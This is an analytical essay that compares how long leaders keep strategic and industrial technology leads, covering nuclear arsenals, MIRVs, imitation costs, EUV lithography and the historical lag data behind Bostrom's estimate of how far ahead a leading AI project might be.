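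The strongest case against the value of a demonstration comes from followers who knew that something was possible, and much of how to do it, but still failed. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had already built one and published its work. Collins found that no team succeeded from written sources alone. The successful teams had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, and even that was not always enough, partly because experienced builders did not always know which details mattered.

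MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American weapons designers. The designers relied on judgement that took years to learn from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if countries stopped designing weapons for long enough, this skill would be lost as the designers died, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

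None of the next four nuclear powers built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although all of them knew that it was possible. But they were poorer or put less labour into the work, so a lack of resources may explain this as much as a lack of skill does.

One reply is that the need for tacit knowledge slows newcomers but doesn't stop them, as China showed by testing a bomb after most Soviet help had ended. Dennis points out that newcomers can also buy some of the skill in the form of equipment. The Nth Country physicists designed a bomb without any apprenticeship, though they never had to build it. Frank told officials that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints.

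Centrifuges for enriching uranium are evidence for both sides. American, British and Soviet engineers all tried them during the war and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them to work with fairly minor changes, and Ord thinks the American and Soviet wartime teams had settled on a design too soon. But the postwar American team relied on Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had learned to build centrifuges while working as a prisoner in the Soviet Union.

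### When a demonstration helps most

A demonstration should help most when a rival has the people and money to do the work but doubts that it will succeed. The clearest case is probably the Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb, if Holloway is right that the American tests of 1954 prompted the search for it. The Soviet Union already had a strong team, working reactors and a government that would pay for almost anything. The German physicists at Farm Hall got the same kind of news but no longer had a project where they could use it.

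A rival also has to hear the news and believe it. Few Americans took the Soviet missile announcement of August 1957 seriously until Sputnik flew. Published results can go unnoticed too. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx compared what happened to the same discovery when separate teams made it in different places at about the same time. They showed that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic work from outside the main centres of commercial research in their field.

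A demonstration helps rivals less if they are already working on the problem, as the Americans were with the Atlas missile before the Soviet R-7 flew. It also does little to settle doubts about things the test doesn't show, such as how much SpaceX spent refurbishing a booster. In AI, by contrast, rivals that already had trained staff and computers needed only months to reproduce the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

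Demonstrations help least when the obstacle is skill in manufacturing, as it was for China's makers of single-crystal turbine blades.

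## Does a lead end when the second power gets the weapon?

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the United States had more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union for about 29 more years, until around 1978. Scholars still disagree about how much the larger arsenal helped the United States once the Soviet Union could strike back.

### Twenty-nine years of superiority

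The warhead counts below come from the Wikipedia article *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*. The American figures closely follow counts that the US government later declassified, while the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | American warheads per Soviet warhead | American surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 | 294 |
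| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 | 2,222 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 | 17,033 |
| 1965 | 31,149 | 6,129 | 5 | 25,020 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 | 14,365 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 | 8,464 |
| 1980 | 23,368 | 30,062 | 0.8 | −6,694 |

The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 60 to 5 between 1950 and 1965, while the American surplus grew from 294 warheads to about 25,000. The lead in 1965 was therefore the smallest since 1949 if measured as a ratio, but the largest yet if measured as a surplus. The totals are also a crude measure, because they count artillery shells for European battlefields alongside missiles that could reach the other country.

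Kristensen and Norris estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that the United States has built more than 66,500 warheads since 1945 and the Soviet Union and Russia about 55,000. The world stockpile peaked in 1986.

### Could the United States have used its monopoly?

During the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Its bomber crews had little experience, no fighter escorts and poor information about their targets.

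Even American war planners did not know how few atomic bombs the country had. An early war plan called for dropping 196 on 20 Soviet cities when the country had nine, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. It assumed that up to 35% of the bombers would be lost. Holloway recounts that in May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have invaded Western Europe.

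Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a strategy based on winning a war rather than deterring one. Airpower theorists reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so it was best to destroy the enemy's bombers first. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured a preventive attack.

The best case for their view is that the United States only had to destroy a few Soviet nuclear plants, or frighten Stalin into giving them up, rather than conquer the country. The Soviet Union could not have hit American cities in return. The United States could also have built bombs faster if it had made them a higher priority after the war.

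American intelligence did not know where all the Soviet nuclear plants were, and bombing them would have delayed the project but left its scientists and uranium in place. Truman would also have had to start a war that killed huge numbers of civilians, and few allies would have supported him. Threats might not have worked either. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and kept the blockade up for almost eleven months while American and British aircraft supplied the city.

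The American nuclear monopoly probably could not have decided a war before 1949. The United States needed at least four years to turn its first bomb into a force that could seriously damage a country as large as the Soviet Union, which was about as long as the Soviet Union needed to build its own bomb.

### The closing window

The American advantage was arguably most usable just after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the United States had 299 warheads, while the Soviet Union had five and no good way to deliver them to American cities. American leaders knew this advantage would not last. On the day Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, he also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, who led the review.

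The resulting paper estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, which it treated as the point of greatest danger. The table above gives 200 for 1955. American analysts had misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by years, but they forecast the stockpile's growth quite well once they knew production had begun. The paper rejected a preventive war, partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and partly because the attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

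The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American advantage a "wasting asset", one that loses value over time. He argues that the expected change in the balance affected policy throughout the early 1950s. In the winter of 1950, when China entered the Korean War, American leaders felt too weak to risk a wider war. By 1953 they had rearmed and were more willing to threaten one. According to a roundtable on his work from H-Diplo, an online network for diplomatic historians, Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe.

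There is good evidence that American officials discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but weaker evidence that they came close to starting one. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites if ordered to.

### How many weapons are enough?

A small arsenal can deter a much larger one if some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Suppose the attacker destroys each weapon with probability *q*, independently of the others. If the defender has *N* weapons, an average of *N*(1 − *q*) will survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *q*^*N*.

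| Soviet warheads | Expected survivors if *q* = 90% | Chance of at least one | Expected survivors if *q* = 99% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1950) | 0.5 | 41% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 200 (1955) | 20 | Almost 100% | 2 | 87% |
| 1,605 (1960) | 160 | Almost 100% | 16 | Almost 100% |

The United States had about twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in both 1955 and 1960. But an attack that destroyed 90% of Soviet weapons would have left 20 in 1955 and 160 in 1960.

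The calculation overstates how many weapons would survive if they stand close together, because one bomb could then destroy several. Weapons that survive also have to reach their targets. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 RAND paper by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, disputed the common belief that deterrence was automatic once both sides had the bomb. It argued that a country that wanted to retaliate had to keep its forces running in peacetime, protect them from attack and get an order through to them. Its bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy their targets. If any of these steps failed, the country could not retaliate, however many warheads it had.

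The Soviet Union could not be confident of doing all this until sometime in the 1960s, when it put missiles in underground silos and on submarines, where they were harder to destroy. By then it had had the bomb for more than a decade, and it still had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union had flown the first intercontinental missile, and American intelligence forecast that it could have as many as 500 within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about how many missiles his factories were making. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

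American satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory. A 1961 intelligence estimate counted four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one unprotected site, against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The article's source is a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND. The US Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but their estimates carried less weight than those of the Air Force, which wanted more missiles.

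The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article concludes that the United States did not need to hurry. This was harder to see in 1958, when the government had no way to count missiles across most of the Soviet Union. The United States built missiles in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist, and so increased its own lead. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba the following year partly to offset the American lead.

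The article applies the same warning to AI. It cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake AI progress fairly easily and so lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to match something that may not be achievable.

### Multiple warheads

A new technology can renew a lead that is running out. In June 1970 the United States deployed the first missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union deployed its own about five years later. Their first flight tests, in 1968 and 1973, were also about five years apart.

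Once missiles could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets (MIRVs), the number of missiles became a poor guide to strength. A 1972 agreement froze each side's missile launchers at roughly the existing level, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. American negotiators could accept the lower number partly because many of their missiles would carry MIRVs. But Soviet missiles were larger, and once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs, the heaviest Soviet type could carry up to ten warheads, compared with three on the main American type. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully.

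MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile has one warhead, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. If each has three, it needs only 667 and keeps 333 in reserve. The United States had an advantage for about five years, after which its own silos were more vulnerable than before.

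### Does the larger arsenal win crises?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks nuclear superiority helps a state in a crisis. He treats a crisis as a contest in which both sides let the risk of nuclear war rise until one gives in. In a simple version, a state holds out as long as the risk is below *v*/*c*, where *v* is the value of winning and *c* is what it would lose in a nuclear war. If winning is worth 1 to both sides, and the stronger side would lose 50 in a war and the weaker side 100, the stronger side will accept a risk of up to 2% and the weaker side only up to 1%.

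*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) tested this on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises. The side with more warheads was more likely to win, even after allowing for other differences between the states. The main weakness is the small number of crises, because pairings from the same crisis are not independent evidence. The United States also had more warheads than its opponent in many of them, so it is hard to separate the effect of its arsenal from that of its wealth and alliances. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev) replies that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters more than its relative size.

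In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) found that nuclear states were no more likely than other states to succeed when they used military threats to demand a change in a target's behaviour. They studied more than 200 of these "compellent" threats from 1918 to 2001. They reason that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory and that using them as punishment would do the attacker too much harm. They accept that the weapons may still deter attacks.

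Kroenig objected to their data set in an exchange of blog posts. One difficulty is that the data mostly test whether having the bomb helps, by comparing nuclear states with all others, and provide little evidence on whether 18,000 warheads are better than 1,600. The data also begin 27 years before the bomb existed.

Robert Jervis gave the best-known argument that having more warheads matters little. Once each side can destroy the other's cities whatever happens, he argued, extra warheads protect neither side, so the outcome of a crisis depends on which side cares more. In the simple model above, a weaker state that values the prize three times as much will accept a 3% risk and outlast the stronger one. Richard Betts, who studied Cold War crises in which leaders made nuclear threats, found that American presidents did not feel safe from retaliation even when the United States was far ahead.

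According to a second H-Diplo roundtable, Kroenig replies that governments kept paying for larger arsenals because they understood something academics had missed. But governments also paid to close a missile gap that did not exist, so their spending is weak evidence that larger arsenals helped.

Later work suggests that the two statistical studies disagree partly because states choose their crises. A hopelessly outgunned state will usually concede before a crisis begins, but it will take great risks if its survival is at stake. Consistent with this, *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) reports that the link between superiority and victory weakens as the gap between arsenals grows. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that states able to stay out of a crisis enter it only when they are well matched, so nobody can predict the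 winner from their arsenals.

Nuclear superiority may help mainly in defence. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a state has a bargaining advantage when it faces coercion, has weak conventional forces and has many more nuclear weapons than its opponent. The United States was in roughly this position over West Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and it kept its troops in the city.

### China's build-up

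China tested its first bomb in 1964 but for decades did not try to match the two largest arsenals. It had about 205 warheads in 1980 and 235 in 2005, by the counts used in the first table. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris put its stockpile at about 250 and thought parity unlikely for several decades. They noted that American intelligence had been pushing back its forecast of a larger Chinese missile force since 2001.

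China then built up its arsenal quickly. Outside estimates put the stockpile at about 600 warheads in 2025, and one projection gives 1,500 for 2035, an increase of about 90 a year. At that rate, China would match the current American military stockpile of about 3,700 around 2060, almost a century after its first nuclear test.

American missile defence may be one reason for the change. Kristensen and Norris thought it could push China towards MIRVs, which China has since put on some of its missiles. A country that expects only twenty warheads to survive an attack has to worry about defences that could stop twenty, but those defences would do little against several hundred.

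## Do latecomers have an advantage?

Every country that built nuclear weapons after the United States knew that they worked and could skip some routes that had failed. Companies and economies that start late can benefit in similar ways, and economists have tried to measure how much. In ordinary industries, an imitator spends about a third less time and money than the innovator. The savings go mostly to followers that already have the necessary skills, and followers often lose more time by starting late than they save once they start.

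### Why being behind might help

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic case for a latecomer advantage in his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, arguing that a poor country can industrialise faster than the pioneers did because it can borrow technology they had to invent. The further behind it is, the more it can borrow. It can also install the newest equipment at once, while older industrial countries still run factories they have already paid for.

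Gerschenkron did not think latecomers caught up automatically. Backward countries were short of capital, entrepreneurs and reliable factory workers, so in the nineteenth century Germany relied on large banks, and Russia on the state, to do what private business had done in Britain.

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), Moses Abramovitz compared output per hour worked in the United States and 15 other industrial countries. The others averaged about three-quarters of the American level in 1870, less than half in 1950 and about three-quarters again in 1979. The advantage of being behind therefore appeared only after 1950. Abramovitz argued that a country catches up quickly only if it is behind in technology but has enough "social capability", meaning education and political, commercial, industrial and financial institutions.

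The weakness of this idea is that once a country has caught up, anyone can say it must have had social capability. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew exactly what the term meant or how to measure it, and he used years of schooling as a rough guide.

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008) offers some support for the borrowing part of the argument. Japan's fast growth from the late nineteenth century, and that of East Asian Tigers such as South Korea and Taiwan after 1950, coincided with a sharp fall in the time these countries took to adopt new technologies.

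### How a follower can overtake

Borrowing technology explains how a follower catches up but not how it gets ahead. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon proposed an explanation in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993). In their model, manufacturers become more productive with experience, which companies share within a country but not across borders. The leading country has more experience and therefore pays higher wages. Then a new method appears that is better in the long run but at first less productive than the old method is for experienced manufacturers.

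These illustrative numbers show what happens next.

| Producer | Output per worker | Wage | Labour cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, old method | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Follower, old method | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Leader, new method, no experience | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Follower, new method, no experience | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Follower, new method, with experience | 12 | 2 | 0.17 |

The follower cannot compete by using the old method, but its low wages let it undercut the leader by using the new one. No company in the leading country wants to switch, because its costs would rise from 0.20 to 0.33 and its domestic competitors would also benefit from whatever it learned. The follower gains experience until it can pay the leader's wages and still sell for less.

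The result depends on a wide wage gap, because the follower could not undercut the leader if its wage were above 1.2. The leader's old experience must also be of little use with the new method. If that experience let the leader start at 14 units per worker, its cost would be 0.14, and it would switch and stay ahead. Finally, the new method must eventually be much better than the old one.

Latecomers to jet engines are at a disadvantage, because each generation of turbine blades builds on experience with the last. Companies are more likely than armed forces to lose a lead by staying with an old technology, since a government can keep funding a new weapon for years while it is still worse than the old one.

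Poorer countries have overtaken richer ones in the use of mobile phone networks, but not in making the equipment, which many of them bought abroad. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated how intensively countries use a technology once they have it, allowing for income. Across 31 technologies, developing economies averaged 53% of the level in advanced ones, but for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks they reached 135%. The 4G figure counts everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

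### What imitation costs

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first systematic measurements of imitation costs in 1981, using data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. They included every stage from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. On average, the imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Fourteen of the products had no imitator yet, so the researchers used the innovating companies' estimates for those.

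Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitators took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, usually because the innovator had specialised know-how that patents did not reveal. The government programmes in earlier sections saved less time than Mansfield's average. The Soviet Union took 83% as long as the United States to build a nuclear submarine, and China saved no time on its stealth fighter.

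Patents made little difference to imitators. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, because a competitor could otherwise often work out what a drug contains and start making it fairly cheaply.

We can't infer much about the length of a lead from a 30% saving in time, because Mansfield measured the imitator's time from when the imitator began work. In a 1985 study of 100 American companies, he found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product worked within about a year.

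Suppose an innovator takes four years from the decision to the launch, so that an imitator needs 2.8.

| When the rival starts | Lag behind the innovator's launch |
|---|---|
| 18 months after the innovator's decision | About 4 months |
| On launch day | 2.8 years |
| One year after launch | 3.8 years |

The first row is optimistic because a rival that starts so early has no finished product to copy. Even so, the rival's start date changes the lag by more than three years, while imitation saves only 1.2 years.

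Competitors have also been arriving sooner. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time from a product's first sale to the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced in 1967–86. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, and some to larger markets.

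This seems to contradict Gilli and Gilli's finding that modern weapons have become harder to copy. But companies often spread their own technology. Mansfield reports that about 75% of the technologies American multinationals passed to subsidiaries in developed countries in 1969–78 were less than five years old, compared with about 27% in the 1960s. Governments try to prevent such transfers of stealth aircraft technology. Agarwal and Gort also measured when a competitor arrived, not when it matched the original.

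### Why 45 years is the wrong base rate

Lags are much longer in studies of whole countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on data from 166 countries over two centuries.

Most of these dates are inferred from the shape of a growth curve. The model assumes that use of a technology grows fast in the first years after a country adopts it and then more slowly. The 2008 version gave an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and its estimates were precise and plausible for only about two-thirds of the pairs of countries and technologies.

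The 45 years is an average over all countries, rich and poor, and most of them bought the technology instead of learning to make it, so it is a poor guide to when a leader will face its first rival. Some of the lag also has nothing to do with copying. Fink and colleagues put the average lag for electric cars at 37 years, counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but the 21 countries they could estimate differed by only about a year because they were waiting for electric cars to become worth buying.

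Adoption has become faster. By the same estimates, countries took an average of 117 years to adopt mechanised spindles (which date from 1779), 49 years to adopt electricity, 14 to adopt personal computers and 2 to adopt 4G. The most recent figures are probably too low, because the data end in 2023, only 14 years after 4G appeared, and include few of the countries that will adopt it last.

After adopting a technology, latecomers also take time to use it as much as the leaders do. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries in the use of a typical technology closes by about 4% a year, so it halves in about 17 years.

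### The advantages of going first

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), listed three ways a pioneer can protect its lead. It can stay ahead in technology through experience, research and patents. It can acquire scarce assets first, as General Groves tried to do with the world's uranium. It can also win customers who would find it expensive to switch. But they also thought followers could save money by learning from the pioneer's work, and could benefit if technology or customers' tastes changed or if the established company was slow to respond.

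Early studies seemed to show that pioneers usually won, with an average market share of about 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found survivorship bias in this work. Two of the main databases contained only companies or brands that still existed. One of the two also let businesses describe themselves, and 52% called themselves pioneers.

Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using magazines and books from the time each market began. In the 36 categories where they could identify the first seller, 47% of the pioneers had failed, and 11% still led. The pioneers' average market share, with failures counted as zero, was 10%. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, half of the pioneers had lost the lead within about five years.

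Excluding pioneers that failed raises the average pioneer's market share from 10% to 19%, so survivorship bias explains almost half of the gap between 10% and the usual estimate of 30%. Much of the rest may come from mistaking later entrants for pioneers. For example, about 30 manufacturers were already selling copying machines when Xerox entered the market in 1959, though many people think Xerox pioneered the office copier.

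Golder and Tellis also found that the companies leading a market when it began to grow quickly had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% of these early leaders later failed. This does not prove that waiting is a good strategy. Golder and Tellis chose these companies because they had succeeded, so the 8% failure rate leaves out late entrants that never gained a large share.

*The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* reports that in 34 categories of everyday consumer goods, surviving pioneers had a larger market share advantage when the second entrant arrived later. The second entrant took more than two decades to eliminate that advantage.

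Cohen and Levinthal warned that a company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field can lose its absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge. Waiting therefore puts a company at little disadvantage only if it keeps up its own research. Similarly, Mansfield found that countries that spent more on research in an industry were quicker to make new products invented elsewhere.

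### Chip lithography, a long industrial lead

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Lithography machines project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

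Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, about 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left, so the light source must be very powerful. ASML makes the light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second.

Others had the idea of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography before ASML. A Japanese researcher printed patterns with EUV light in the mid-1980s, and American laboratories and chipmakers did much of the early development. ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006. AMD and IBM used one to make a working test chip in 2008, but Samsung did not start commercial production with EUV until 2018.

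Nikon and Canon, ASML's main competitors, had the skills to follow it into EUV lithography but gave up. ASML spent more than €6 billion on the technology, and its largest customers helped pay for the research. It delivered only 44 EUV machines in 2024, so a second maker would have to recover similar costs from part of a small market. ASML also has a close partnership with the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. That partnership is an example of what Lieberman and Montgomery call scarce assets.

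China could not buy the machines because the Dutch government has never licensed their export there. *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with engineers recruited from Western companies. They finished it in early 2025, according to Asia Times's summary of the story. The prototype nearly filled a factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet made working chips.

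The engineers who built China's prototype EUV machine used parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. Dir.bg's *Бивши инженери на ASML тайно са изградили в Китай прототип на EUV-литограф* reports that some of the recruits had worked for ASML and received false identity documents. The mirrors are the hardest part to reproduce. These details all come from one investigation based on unnamed sources, so agreement between reports does not make them more certain.

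The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, which is still years earlier than analysts had expected, according to a Reuters story copied on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. "Working chips" could mean test chips or commercial production, which came ten years apart in the West.

| Milestone | ASML and its customers | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
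| First ASML or Chinese EUV prototype | 2006 | Early 2025 | About 19 years |
| Working test chip | 2008 | 2028 to 2030 (expected) | 20 to 22 years |
| Commercial production | 2018 | No date | More than 8 years, still open |

ASML and its customers took 12 years to get from the first prototypes to commercial production. At 70% of that time, Mansfield's average for imitators, China would need a little over eight years and reach commercial production around 2033. This estimate is rough, since the engineers from ASML could speed up the work and the missing mirrors could slow it down.

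Reports from 2026 suggest that China still has much to do in EUV lithography. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts for commercial production. Jo (2026) reached a similar judgement a few days later in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

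China is also still catching up with the previous generation. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company had begun making the most advanced type of DUV machine, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML has sold such machines since the mid-2000s, and the Chinese ones remain far from matching ASML's.

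Export controls probably lengthened China's lag by denying it machines to use and study. But they also gave China a much stronger reason to build its own than it had when its chipmakers could expect to buy from ASML.

### Does being first matter less than wide adoption?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity across the whole economy over several decades. He thinks the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains most, even if another country invented it or makes the best version. Many other scholars think that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

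One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He argues that the United States pulled ahead because machine tools and standardised parts spread through many of its industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because the United States spread computing more widely and trained more people to use it.

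Comin and Mestieri (2014) studied 25 technologies over two centuries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* They found that poor countries' delay in adopting new technologies shrank relative to that of rich countries, but the gap in how widely the two groups eventually used them grew. They estimate these two trends account for most of the change in the distribution of income between countries.

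Cause and effect are hard to separate here because rich countries can afford to use more of everything. Ding also studies few cases, and the United States had other advantages over Germany and Japan, including a larger population and home market.

His argument is about economic power over decades, and it fits single weapons less well. The United States did not need to spread stealth technology through its economy to benefit from the F-117. But Britain's success with radar in 1940 shows that wide, well-organised use can matter in war too.

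## What do the historical cases show when they are put together?

Historians can date the first and second possessors of ten strategic technologies well enough to compare the lags between them. The median lag was 39 months, but the lags ranged from four months to about 34 years.

| Technology | Milestone | Leader | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | First in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
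| Crewed spacecraft | First person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 |
| Intercontinental missile | First full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |
| Jet aircraft | First flight | Germany, August 1939 | Britain, May 1941 | 21 |
| Hydrogen bomb | First two-stage test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 |
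| Nuclear-powered submarine | First under way on nuclear power | United States, January 1955 | Soviet Union, July 1958 | 41 |
| Atomic bomb | First test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads (MIRV) | First deployment | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 60 |
| Reusable orbital booster | First landing | SpaceX, December 2015 | Blue Origin, November 2025 | 119 |
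| Stealth combat aircraft | Entry into service | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | About 400 |

Six of the ten lags are between 15 and 60 months. The mean is 76 months, almost twice the median, because the stealth lag accounts for more than half of the total.

### How much the milestones matter

Most of these lags run from the leader's first demonstration to the rival's, but the MIRV and stealth lags run from deployment to deployment. Measuring all ten by the first successful flight or test shortens the missile lag to 4 months and the stealth lag to 28½ years, but the median stays at 39 months.

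The median moves much more when the definition of the capability changes. Under the loosest reasonable definitions, Alan Shepard's suborbital flight matches Yuri Gagarin's, so the lag in human spaceflight is 23 days. Any vertical landing from space counts as a reusable booster, so Blue Origin leads SpaceX by 28 days. The lag is 9 months for the hydrogen bomb if the Soviet device of 1953 counts, 5 months for the jet if running an engine on a test stand counts, and 12 years for stealth if it is measured only from the F-22 to the J-20.

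Under stricter definitions, a rival catches up only when it matches the leader's quality or numbers. The United States needed 76 months to match Soviet lifting power in space. The Soviet Union needed about 17 years to put submarine machinery on rafts and 33 to match the number of American warheads. China needed about 20 years to match the thrust of the F-22's engine, and the Soviet Union needed about six to field a solid-fuel intercontinental missile. For cases without a parity date, the calculation below keeps the original lag, so the true median is probably higher.

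| Measure | Median in months | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones in the first table | 39 | 4 | About 400 |
| First successful flight or test in every case | 39 | 4 | 343 |
| Loosest definition of the capability | 7 | Under 1 | About 140 |
| Matching the leader's quality or numbers | At least 98 | 10 | 400 or more |

The median lead for the same ten technologies is therefore either seven months or more than eight years, depending on how the lead is measured. The shorter figure is closer to how long a leader can expect to be the only one with a rough version of a new technology, and the longer figure is closer to how long it can expect to have the better version.

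### Bostrom's six races

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a similar table of dates for ten countries and six technologies. The leader was ahead of its nearest rival by roughly 49 months for fission bombs, 36 for fusion bombs, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for MIRVs. *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) notes for an online reading group, summarises his conclusion as a gap of "a few months to a few years". Bostrom used that range to judge how far ahead the first advanced AI project might be.

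The median of Bostrom's six gaps is 20 months. For the same six technologies, the milestones in the first table give 26 months, so his choice of technologies accounts for most of the difference from 39 months. His milestones also vary. He dates missiles from deployment, which makes the United States the leader, and counts Shepard's flight as human spaceflight. His table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but the 36-month gap runs to the 1955 test. He acknowledges in a note that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

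He chose technologies that the two superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons, so both were almost certainly trying to get them. His cases do not include stealth, although American stealth aircraft had been in service for about 30 years when he wrote and no rival had fielded one. Including stealth would extend the range beyond "a few years".

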